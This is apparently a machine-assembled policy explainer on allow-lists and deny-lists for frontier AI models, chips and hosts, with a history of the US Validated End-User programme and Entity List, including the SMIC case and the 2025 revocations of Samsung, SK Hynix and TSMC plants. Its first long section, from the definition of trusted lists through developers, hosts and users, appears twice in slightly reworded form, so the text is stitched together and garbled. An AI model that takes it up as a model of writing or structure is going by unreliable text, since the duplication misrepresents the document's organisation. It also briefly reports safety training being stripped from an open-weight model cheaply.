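# Trusted-developer and trusted-host lists for frontier AI, and how politics can shape them

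## What a trusted list decides and how it can fail

A trusted list, or allow-list, names organisations that may receive something restricted. Others may receive it only case by case, or not at all. A deny-list names organisations that may not receive the thing, or that need an extra licence for it, and everyone else may receive it by default. Formally putting an organisation on either list is called designation.

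In artificial intelligence, trusted lists usually control access to frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the time) or to the chips and data centres that run them. Since 2007, the US Commerce Department's Validated End-User programme has let some pre-approved foreign companies receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In 2026, the White House helped choose the "trusted partners" that receive certain AI models before general release. AI companies also keep their own lists of customers to whom they will offer their strongest models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, traces that practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

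### Why anyone gates AI

Most AI systems don't need access restrictions. The argument for restricting access starts with a few models whose skills could help attackers as well as defenders, chiefly in finding and exploiting software flaws and potentially in biology and chemistry. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) criticizes how Washington runs its reviews but agrees that these technologies are dual-use and that governments have reviewed such technologies before release for decades. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025, using a commercially available model and custom software built around it.

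A trusted list also needs a point where it can be enforced, and the AI supply chain has several that only a few firms control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, finds that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models), and that the top three cloud providers hold 63 percent of the cloud market. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines are needed to make advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A government with authority over one of these firms can restrict processors, equipment, design tools or cloud services for much of the world. But no country controls the whole chain. American designers rely on Asian factories, which rely on foreign equipment.

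A standing objection to trusted lists is that they only work if people cannot get similar capabilities elsewhere. RUSI notes that some open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing in on frontier systems in tests of cyber skill, although for now only closed models have the most advanced skill at exploiting flaws. If a free model does the job nearly as well, a list keeps honest organisations waiting while hostile ones use the free model. How much a list protects therefore depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of freely available ones, and that lead can shrink while the list stays in force.

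The restricted items differ a good deal in what the supplier can do after handing them over.

| Restricted item | What a listed organisation gets | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A copy to run, alter and pass on | Very little |
| Use through an interface | Answers from a model on the supplier's machines | Monitor, slow down, patch or cut off use |
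| Early access before release | A head start over everyone else | Cut off use, until general release ends the advantage |
| Chips | Hardware that can train or run many models | Refuse further sales, and try to check where the chips are |
| Rented computing | Time on another company's chips | Log use and end the contract |

The gap between the first two rows matters most. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company hosting its own model can investigate abuse and revoke access, but can do neither for a copy that someone has downloaded. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. A company can quickly reverse a mistaken decision to let someone use an interface, but it can't reverse a mistaken decision to hand over weights.

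Being on a list also doesn't determine how much access an organisation gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. At the lowest, black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs and get minimal information about it. At the highest, white-box access, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. The timing of access varies too. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the trusted-partner programme, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the partners do.

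### Why the default matters

The terms "allow-list" and "deny-list" come from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, uses the older name *whitelist* for an allow-list, and one of its definitions is a register of entities that receive a particular privilege, service or access. NIST describes a deny-list as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks. Either kind of list can treat a well-known organisation in nearly the same way, but an unknown organisation is excluded by default under an allow-list and admitted under a deny-list.

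Suppose a six-person security start-up, registered in Lisbon last month and unknown to officials, wants a restricted model to look for flaws in hospital software. Under a deny-list, it gets the model the day it asks because nobody has named it. Under an allow-list, it is refused for the same reason. If the six people were instead a front for a criminal group, and officials knew just as little about them, the results would be the same. A deny-list's default of granting access therefore puts the public at risk when officials don't know who an applicant is, while an allow-list's default of refusing it shuts out legitimate newcomers.

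IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes refusal by default as the stronger guarantee "for well-defined environments", though it requires more administration and is less flexible. An office network is such an environment because its manager can list every program it runs, but nobody can list every organisation in the world with a good use for a frontier model, and that set changes every week.

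Engineers also prefer refusal because its mistakes are easier to notice. A legitimate user who cannot log in complains within minutes, while an intruder who gets in keeps quiet. When a list covers organisations, mistaken refusals come to light this way only if the refused organisation knows the list exists and has somebody to complain to. One of NIST's definitions of allow-listing includes a clear and timely process for adding exceptions. Without that process, an allow-list tends to favour organisations that officials already know. Access to the rules can follow a similar pattern. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that in August 2026 the White House previewed its framework for reviewing frontier models to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public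 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by 28 groups from the left and right, argues that sharing a framework only with the largest companies may entrench them.

### Developers, hosts and users

A list can include three kinds of organisation: developers, which train models; hosts, which operate the data centres or clouds that models run on; and users, which apply models to some purpose. Large technology companies often fill all three roles, but vetting a company for one role reveals little about whether it is safe in the others.

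For a developer, the facts concern the model and how well the company protects it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file the amount of computing used in training, the amount and origin of the training data, the security protecting key components, and the results of their own tests. A trusted-developer list would need much the same information, and somebody would have to check it, since nearly all of it comes from the developer. Any developer could join the proposed registry by filing, without a licence, so it is not an allow-list. But the paper also proposes that customers use only registered models, so a developer that failed to file could be shut out in practice.

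Deciding whether to trust a host means considering first where its chips are and then who its customers are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that locating chips is often necessary for verifying anything else about them, such as whether somebody is using them for something dangerous. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on earlier work that describes cloud providers as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, so a listed host is also a gatekeeper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out how this would work through know-your-customer checks, borrowed from banking, in which the provider verifies each client's identity, records its intended AI projects, checks its name against sanctions lists and logs its use. One bad host can therefore let in many bad users, because a government that lists a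 host is trusting its judgement about companies the government has never examined.

Users are the most numerous and, I would guess in most cases, the hardest to judge, because what matters is what they intend.

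## What a trusted list decides and how it can fail

A trusted list, or allow-list, names organisations that may receive something restricted. Others may receive it only case by case, or not at all. A deny-list names organisations that may not receive it or that need an extra licence, and everyone else may receive it by default. Formally putting an organisation on either kind of list is called designation.

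Trusted lists in artificial intelligence usually restrict access to frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) or to the chips and data centres that run them. Since 2007, the US Commerce Department's Validated End-User programme has pre-approved some foreign companies to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In 2026 the White House helped choose the "trusted partners" that receive certain AI models before general release. AI companies also keep lists of customers they will offer their strongest models to. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI, traces this practice to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with selected partners.

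### Why anyone gates AI

Most AI systems need no access restrictions. The argument for restrictions concerns a few models whose skills could help attackers as well as defenders, chiefly in finding and exploiting software flaws and potentially in biology and chemistry. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises how Washington runs its reviews, but accepts that these models are dual-use and that governments have reviewed dual-use technologies before release for decades. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, with custom software around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

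A trusted list also needs a point where it can be enforced, and the AI supply chain has several chokepoints where a few firms dominate. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models) and that the top three providers hold 63 percent of cloud infrastructure. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed for advanced chipmaking, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A government with authority over one of these firms can restrict processors, equipment, design tools or cloud services for much of the world. But no country controls the whole chain, because American designers rely on Asian factories, which in turn rely on foreign equipment.

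One standing objection is that a trusted list only works if people cannot get similar capabilities elsewhere. RUSI notes that some open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing in on frontier systems in tests of cyber skill, although closed models are still the best at exploiting flaws for now. If a free model does the job nearly as well, a list keeps honest organisations waiting while hostile ones use the free model. How much a list protects therefore depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of freely available ones, and that lead can shrink while the list is in force.

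The restricted items differ a good deal in what the supplier can do after handing them over.

| Restricted item | What a listed organisation gets | What the supplier can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A copy to run, alter and pass on | Very little |
| Use through an interface | Answers from a model on the supplier's machines | Monitor, slow down, patch or cut off use |
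| Early access before release | A head start over everyone else | Cut off use, until general release ends the advantage |
| Chips | Hardware that can train or run many models | Refuse further sales, and try to check where the chips are |
| Rented computing | Time on another company's chips | Log use and end the contract |

The distinction between access to a model's weights and access through an interface matters most, because a supplier that trusts the wrong customer can quickly cut off interface access but cannot take back weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a company hosting its own model can investigate abuse and revoke access, but can do neither for a copy that someone has downloaded. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under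 $200 of computing.

Being on a list also does not determine how much access an organisation gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three levels. The lowest is black-box access, where testers see only the model's inputs and outputs and get minimal information about it. The highest is white-box access to the model's inner workings, with comprehensive information. When access begins can vary too. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the trusted-partner programme, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before the partners do.

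### Why the default matters

The terms allow-list and deny-list come from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has an entry for *whitelist*, the older name for an allow-list. One of its definitions is a register of entities that receive a particular privilege, service or access. NIST describes a deny-list as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks. The two kinds of list can treat a well-known organisation in much the same way, but only a deny-list lets in an organisation that nobody knows.

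When officials know nothing about an applicant, the type of list decides whether it gets access. Suppose the applicant is a six-person security start-up, registered in Lisbon last month, that wants a restricted model to look for flaws in hospital software. Under a deny-list it gets the model the day it asks, because nobody has named it, and under an allow-list it is refused for the same reason. If the six people are a front for a criminal group, the allow-list stops them and the deny-list lets them through. Officials' ignorance therefore puts the public at risk under a deny-list and shuts out legitimate newcomers under an allow-list.

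IEEE, the engineers' professional body, describes refusal by default as the stronger guarantee "for well-defined environments", though it requires more administration and reduces flexibility. The limit to well-defined environments matters because a manager can list every program an office network runs, but nobody can list every organisation in the world with a good use for a frontier model.

Engineers also prefer refusal because its mistakes are easier to notice, since a legitimate user who cannot log in complains within minutes and an intruder does not report getting in. The same holds for lists of organisations only if a refused organisation knows the list exists and has somebody to complain to. One of NIST's definitions of allow-listing accordingly includes a clear and timely process for adding exceptions.

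Without such a process, an allow-list tends to favour organisations that officials already know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that access to the rules followed a similar pattern in August 2026, when the White House previewed its framework for reviewing frontier models to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), signed by 28 groups, argues that sharing a framework only with the largest companies may entrench them.

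### Developers, hosts and users

A list can include developers, hosts and users. A developer trains a model, a host operates the data centre or cloud where the model runs, and a user applies it to some purpose. Large technology companies often fill all three roles, but they should be vetted separately for each, because evidence that a company is safe in one role is little evidence that it is safe in another.

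For a developer, the relevant facts concern the model and how well the company guards it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file the computing used in training, the amount and origin of the training data, the security around key components, and the results of their own tests. A list of trusted developers would require much the same information, and somebody to check it, since nearly all of it comes from the developer. Developers would enter the proposed registry by filing and would need no licence, so it is not an allow-list. But customers would be required to use only registered models, so a developer that failed to file could be shut out in practice.

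A government deciding whether to trust a host has to consider where its chips are and who its customers are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating chips as often a necessary step towards verifying anything else about them, such as whether somebody is using them for something dangerous. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on earlier work that describes cloud providers as potential record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, which would make a listed host a gatekeeper too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes know-your-customer checks, borrowed from banking, in which the cloud provider would verify each client's identity, ask for documents on its intended AI projects, compare its name with sanctions lists and log its use. A government that lists a host is trusting the host's judgement about companies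 the government has never examined, so one careless host can let in many bad users.

Users are the hardest to judge, because the judgment depends heavily on what they intend. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, suggests verifying an organisation's legal status, assessing its security practices and internal controls, and running background checks on specific staff. Higher levels of access could also require details of the intended use. An inspector can only record that stated use and later compare it with the logs, whereas chips can be counted directly. Biology has a precedent for stricter checks. Under the US Federal Select Agent program, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, organisations that handle certain dangerous substances disclose which ones they hold and who has access, and the government follows up with inspections and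 background checks.

### Five questions about any list

1. Who decides? Toh and Jain describe three arrangements. Developers can sort access themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Or an independent body can certify against published tests, which is what they recommend.
2. By what criteria? De Mooy observes that export-control rules have long published thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials can keep a test secret and still tell companies what standard they have to meet.
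3. On what evidence? Two lists with identical criteria will differ greatly if one list-keeper accepts a signed form and the other sends an inspector. Secret intelligence is a special difficulty, since an organisation cannot rebut what it cannot see.
4. For how long? McKernon and colleagues would have developers confirm or update their entries twice a year. De Mooy, writing about reviews of models, wants a maximum period and also a rule for what happens when it runs out (in her scheme, the model goes on release).
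5. With what appeal? De Mooy asks for a written explanation, a specified path out of restriction and an appeal to another government authority. An appeal to the official who made the decision is worth much less.

### Four ways to fail

Wrongful inclusion gives access to an organisation that does not meet the criteria, and wrongful exclusion denies it to one that does. Drift occurs when a listed organisation's security, ownership or conduct changes but the list is not updated. Political designation means listing, refusing or delisting an organisation for reasons outside the stated criteria, such as favour, retaliation or bargaining.

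Stricter checks reduce wrongful inclusion but increase wrongful exclusion. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are hostile, and the list-keeper's check catches 90% of hostile applicants but also refuses 5% of honest ones. The check stops 9 hostile organisations and admits 1, but it also refuses about 50 of the 990 honest ones. These figures are invented, but wherever hostile applicants are rare enough, even a good check refuses more honest organisations than hostile ones. Those refusals may well be justified for model weights, because a hostile organisation that gets the weights keeps its copy for good. The case for them is much weaker for an interface with good monitoring.

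Better initial checks don't prevent drift, because the original decision may have been sound. For example, a host could pass inspection, and two years later a new owner could buy it and cut the security staff. Drift also occurs when a company on a deny-list fixes the fault that put it there but stays on the list.

A designation is political because of the reason behind it, so it can be political and still be correct. If a secure, well-run company gets onto a list through a friend in government, it still meets the criteria, and an audit of its security would find nothing wrong. The harm is to the equally secure rival without such a friend, and to every company that concludes that connections are the way to get listed.

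### Telling politics from a judgement about security

An elected government is entitled to make strict judgements about security. It has intelligence that companies lack, and voters may well have chosen it because it distrusts certain foreign suppliers. RUSI worries about the American arrangements but accepts that government access to models is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. A designation is a security judgement rather than a political one if the government acted on a reason that it had stated beforehand and would apply to any other organisation in the same position. De Mooy similarly distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and accountability, from discretion, which she says rests on relationships and too often on politics.

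This test can fail in three ways. If the criteria are as broad as "the national interest", almost any reason meets them. Officials can also write criteria that target one company, so that a hostile decision follows the rules. And if no criteria are public, outsiders can't check a decision against them, so even an honest official can't clear herself of suspicion.

Motives are also often mixed. If a company has both poor security and an enemy in the cabinet, it is useful to ask whether the government would have made the same decision without the quarrel. Governments and companies both have considerable incentives to let reasons other than security influence the list. RUSI suggests that being named a trusted partner may bring a commercial advantage, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over computing creates a risk of capture by incumbent AI firms and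 abuse by authoritarian governments.

Outsiders can't see officials' motives, so they have to infer them from circumstantial evidence. Suppose officials remove a cloud company from a trusted list, citing weak security, a week after its chief executive publicly criticizes a minister. The timing is suspicious, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an inspection may have ended that same week. It is stronger evidence if nothing new about the company's security emerged between the criticism and the removal.

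Comparing a removed company with its rivals is more informative. If a rival with the same weakness stays on the list, the stated reason cannot explain why the two were treated differently. But a true match is hard to find, since officials may know something about one company that they cannot publish. Shifting reasons are easier to spot from outside. For example, the government may first cite weak security, then foreign ownership, then the company's attitude. New evidence can justify a new reason, but if a government drops each reason as the company answers it and never changes the decision, it probably made the decision first and found reasons for it later.

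The most telling sign is the government restoring the company as part of a bargain, though what that shows depends on the terms. Accepting outside audits or selling a foreign stake deals with the risk, but dropping a lawsuit or handing over a share of revenue leaves the company no more secure than when officials called it dangerous.

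## How export-control lists admit and remove companies, 2007 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, runs both an allow-list, the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which dates from June 2007, and a deny-list, the older Entity List. A single committee of officials decides who goes on each. BIS created neither list for AI, but it opened the VEU programme to data centres in 2024, and anyone designing a list for AI can learn from the long record of both.

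### Joining the Validated End-User list

An American firm that wants to ship a controlled machine to a factory in China ordinarily applies for a licence that names the machine and the factory. Officials from several departments then study both and often attach conditions, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, officials do most of this work in advance by vetting the buyer and approving particular goods for particular sites.

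A buyer, or one of its suppliers, applies by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. Under the bureau's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, the applicant describes the buyer's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate relationship with government or military organisations. It lists every item it wants, the item's export classification and intended use, and the address of every site that will use the item. Someone with authority to bind the buyer signs a statement that the buyer will follow the programme's rules, will not divert the goods and will allow on-site reviews by US officials. The government can also nominate a company, which may decline.

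BIS sets out the criteria in *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, section 748.15 of its regulations. In the November 2024 version, officials consider whether the company has a record of engaging only in appropriate uses, whether it has complied with US export controls, and whether it can guard against misuse and diversion. They also consider its technology plans, its relationships with US and foreign companies, its consent to on-site reviews, and the export controls of the country where it operates. The section sets no threshold for approval, and the words "including but not limited to" let officials consider other factors. It is more specific about use, allowing listed companies in China to use the goods only for civil purposes and those in India to use them for civil or military purposes.

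Commerce reviews each application before the other departments do. When GAO examined this review in 2008, Commerce staff checked the applicant's ownership and compliance history, searched for adverse enforcement information, assessed whether the requested goods fit the company's business, and had the intelligence agencies vet the parties.

The application then goes to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from other agencies as appropriate. The bureau's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* gives the committee 30 days to decide once every member agency has the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the company. Every member has to agree. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a higher interagency committee, but the supplement doesn't give the company a similar option.

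A refusal does the company fairly little harm, because it triggers no new licence requirement and suppliers can still apply for licences to ship to the company as before. Wrongful exclusion is therefore much less serious here than on a list that provides the only access to the restricted item. A refused chipmaker has more paperwork and uncertainty, whereas a security firm that fails to become a trusted partner for an AI model may have to wait for general release.

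### Staying on it

Approval does not expire, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) noted in a rule amending the list. The programme therefore depends on finding out when a listed company has changed.

Some of that information comes from suppliers. Before the first shipment, an exporter must get the listed company to certify how it will use the goods. Companies that re-export goods to a listed buyer from another country report the buyer's name and the quantity and value of what they sent every February. BIS reviews records periodically and can ask to inspect them on site.

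A listed company must promptly tell BIS about any material change to what it said in its application, because Section 748.15 treats everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. This is the rule most directly aimed at changes in a company after it is listed. Its weakness is that the company has to report facts that could make it lose its status, such as the sale of a stake to a military supplier. In 2008 Commerce told GAO that it did not rely on such reports alone, and that it also reviewed each listed company every six months using public data, intelligence assessments and information from its enforcement unit.

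BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a company's status, wholly or in part. According to its *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), officials compare confidential business information with the criteria and must revoke the status of a company or one of its plants if a material change means it no longer qualifies. The public gets no chance to comment, which protects trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the evidence supported a revocation.

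### Going on the Entity List, and getting off

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may add an organisation to the Entity List when there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific and articulable facts, that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, a standard BIS restated in a September 2025 rule (BIS, 2025). Section 744.11 of the regulations also covers organisations that pose a significant risk of becoming involved in such activities. BIS therefore does not need a conviction or even a completed offence to list an organisation. "Foreign policy interests" also cover much more than weapons or military use.

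Exports to a listed organisation need an additional licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), officials generally review applications with a presumption of denial, though exporters can always apply. The policy varies by entry, and some entries allow case-by-case review of certain goods.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) introduced the right to request removal in an August 2008 rule that also widened the grounds for listing. A listed organisation writes to the End-User Review Committee, in English, with its reasons. The committee reviews the request, and a senior Commerce official sends a written decision. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for requesting removal or modification* describes that decision as the agency's final action. The request is therefore reviewed by the same committee that listed the organisation, which falls short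 of the appeal to a separate authority that De Mooy recommends for AI models.

The committee reviews the whole list once a year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and any member agency can propose a change at other times. This gives some protection against stale entries, but the voting rules make removal difficult.

### Why it takes more votes to trust than to distrust

Under Bureau of Industry and Security procedures, the committee needs a majority to add a name to the Entity List and unanimity to remove or modify an entry. For the VEU list, it needs unanimity to add a company and only a majority to remove one.

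| | Validated End-User list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of list | Allow-list | Deny-list |
| Vote to add a name | Unanimous | Majority |
| Vote to remove a name | Majority | Unanimous |
| Effect of being listed | Approved goods need no individual licence | Exports need an extra licence, which BIS generally presumes it will deny |
| Main check on old entries | Reports, record reviews and discretionary site visits | Annual committee review |

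On both lists, it takes fewer votes to restrict a company than to free it from a restriction. One department's opposing vote is enough to keep a company off the allow-list or on the deny-list, but not to block a new restriction that the other three departments support.

Suppose each of the four main departments has a 70% chance of supporting a proposal and decides independently. A proposal to add a company to the Entity List, which needs three votes, would pass about 65% of the time, while a proposal to remove one, which needs all four, would pass about 24% of the time. With equally good evidence, a company would be nearly three times as likely to be added as removed.

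Real departments don't vote independently. They see much of the same intelligence and answer to the same president, and if all four always voted together, the gap would disappear. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one department to do a company a favour that the others oppose, but it is a much weaker obstacle to political pressure when the White House wants all four to agree.

The rules suit a government that worries more about wrongly including a company on its allow-list than about wrongly excluding one, which is reasonable for goods with military uses. They disadvantage companies whose circumstances have improved. If a company on the Entity List sells the subsidiary that caused its listing, it still has to satisfy every department, including any that wants to keep it listed for another reason. In a September update to the list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added 32 organisations,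 23 of them under China, removed two addresses from one entry under Russia, and corrected typographical errors in 27 other entries.

### What critics found in the first year

Commerce approved the first five Chinese companies for the VEU programme in October 2007. Three months later, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks weapons-related trade, argued in *In China We Trust?* (2008) that two of the five did not meet the selection criteria.

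One was the chipmaker Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military equipment and consumer electronics, held a majority stake in it through a chain of companies. The US Justice Department had called one of the conglomerate's other subsidiaries a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army", and the State Department had sanctioned another subsidiary in 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The second company, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, was jointly owned by Boeing, the American materials firm Hexcel, and AVIC I, a Chinese state group that built fighters and nuclear-capable bombers.

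The Wisconsin Project's case was based on who owned the two companies and what their affiliates had done. It warned that a listed company could import more than it needed and divert the surplus to a military affiliate, and that the only penalty might be losing its status. This is weaker than evidence of an actual diversion, but the criteria did not require officials to wait for one. The programme was supposed to select companies with a clean civilian record.

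Part of the disagreement was over whether "the company" included its parent. Commerce officials told GAO that they made no visits before approving the first five companies because committee members already knew them from their long licensing histories. Such a history shows how a company has behaved as a customer, but much less about what its parent would do with easier access to American goods. A company with a spotless compliance record can still have a military owner. The Wisconsin Project also suspected a commercial motive, since Commerce had advertised that the five companies accounted for 18% of licensed US exports to China in 2006. Choosing large, familiar customers removes the most paperwork, and officials may have given that too much weight.

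If approving Hua Hong NEC was a mistake, it was wrongful inclusion rather than drift, because the ownership ties already existed when Commerce approved it. The company stayed on the list despite the criticism. When it later merged with another listed chipmaker, BIS replaced both old names with the merged firm's, according to *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users* by the compliance company Visual Compliance.

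In a review published in September 2008, GAO examined whether Commerce could detect a problem after approving a company. Commerce had called on-site reviews a key mechanism for ensuring compliance, but it had started the programme without an agreement with Beijing to allow them. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese organisations needed its permission to host foreign governments for export-control investigations, so it could block an inspection even if the company had agreed to it.

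Commerce tried to use a 2004 agreement on checking exported goods, which required the buyer to obtain a statement from the Chinese government for its shipments. The VEU rules did not require this statement, and some suppliers avoided it by continuing to use ordinary licences. The two governments postponed the one on-site review that Commerce had requested. Even with permission, it was unclear how Commerce would have conducted a review. It had circulated draft procedures for choosing which companies to visit but had written none for the visits themselves, and its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of none.

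GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until both problems were fixed. Commerce refused, saying that the 2004 agreement covered all export-control inspections, that general procedures already existed and that it would tailor guidance to each company. GAO replied that the general procedures dealt with individual shipments, whereas a VEU review was meant to examine the company more broadly. GAO's argument seems stronger, given that no review had yet taken place. But its findings cover only the programme's first year, when companies were barely using it. By June 2008 only one of the three companies approved for chipmaking equipment or materials had received any under the programme, and about 94% of US exports of such equipment to China were still made under licences.

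### How many checks can Commerce make?

There is little public data on inspections. GAO counted 1,466 licences that Commerce approved for semiconductor equipment and materials going to China in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. Of these, 903 (about 62%) required Commerce to check the goods after shipment. In such a check, an official visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them for the stated purpose.

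GAO described the number of checks on such goods in China as limited, but Commerce barred it from publishing the total, even though such figures had been public before. Commerce argued that violators could use the numbers to see where it was looking. That argument has some merit, particularly for breakdowns by country and type of goods. But without a total, nobody outside government can tell whether Commerce carried out most of the 903 checks it was supposed to make or only a few.

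Commerce hoped that the VEU programme would ease this shortage by freeing staff from reviewing well-known buyers so they could concentrate on obscure ones. But one of its office directors told GAO that licence applications were rising every year while resources were finite, so the time saved might only keep scrutiny at its current level. The programme could also reduce inspection of the listed companies. An ordinary licence often comes with a mandatory check, while officials can choose whether to visit a VEU company. If they don't visit, listed companies may get less physical inspection than unlisted ones.

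### SMIC, from trusted buyer to listed threat

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) was already China's largest and most advanced chipmaker in 2008, and it was an early member of the VEU list. Its approval grew from four plants to five in 2014 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List.

SMIC had left the VEU list four years earlier, in December 2016. BIS wrote at the time that it was acting at the company's request and "not in response to activities of concern". When Commerce came to see SMIC as a threat, SMIC was an ordinary buyer whose suppliers needed licences for controlled goods. The case is therefore not quite an example of a trusted list failing to notice that a company had changed.

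Whether the VEU list included a military supplier before 2016 depends on when SMIC's military links began. In *Commerce Adds China's SMIC to the Entity List* (2020), the US Department of Commerce cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology. That doctrine applies to Chinese industry in general, but the department also cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". If those dealings began after 2016, the committee had not failed. If they began earlier, it had let a military supplier receive American equipment without individual licences, and the periodic reviews had not detected the links.

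SMIC's case better shows how much a government's view of a company can change in a few years. Changes at SMIC and in Washington may both have contributed. SMIC was one of 77 organisations that BIS added at the same time, for reasons that included human rights abuses and China's claims in the South China Sea, according to the law firm Thompson Hine in *Commerce Publishes Additions to Entity List Including China's SMIC* (2020). Even so, officials would consider licences for some goods case by case, according to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, in *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China*.

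### The 2025 revocations

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would take the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix off the VEU list at the end of the year. Its rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), covered Samsung China, SK hynix China and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian). SK Hynix had acquired the Dalian plant from Intel earlier that year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The rule did not cover the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which received a separate notice that its Nanjing plant would lose VEU status on the same date, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US limits TSMC chipmaking tool shipments to China* (2025).

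In the rule, BIS alleged no misconduct and gave no reason for the decision. It explained the decision in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). BIS called the programme a "Biden-era loophole" that let a handful of foreign companies send chipmaking equipment to China without licences, and said no American-owned factory had this privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration was committed to closing loopholes, particularly those that put US companies at a competitive disadvantage.

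The label is misleading about the age of the programme, which was 18 years old and had listed Samsung's plant by 2014. According to BIS, the Biden administration widened the programme in 2023 so that selected foreign chipmakers could receive most American goods, software and technology without a licence. That was a far larger privilege than the original item-by-item approvals, and a new administration could reasonably want to withdraw it.

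The public evidence points to a change in US policy rather than in the companies' conduct. BIS promised to license them to keep running their existing plants, which it would be unlikely to do if it had found that they had diverted equipment. It also said that no foreign-owned chip factory in China would keep the privilege, so it was not singling out one company for punishment. But it would not license the companies to expand capacity or upgrade technology. That limit is not obviously needed for parity with American firms, and it fits an aim of holding back chipmaking in China at least as well.

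This makes the decision hard to classify. Competitive parity is not among the factors that section 748.15 names, although its open-ended wording leaves room for it. The reason was public and general, which counts against favour or retaliation. But the 2016 explanation of revocation was about listed companies that had changed and no longer met the criteria. Here, companies lost their status even though they may have kept every promise, and better compliance could not have kept them on the list. For a company deciding whether to invest in meeting a list's conditions, the risk of being removed despite complying matters as much as the risk of failing an inspection. *Fab in China*, by the German technology site heise online, reported that TSMC had warned investors in its annual report that the government could revoke the exemption at any time.

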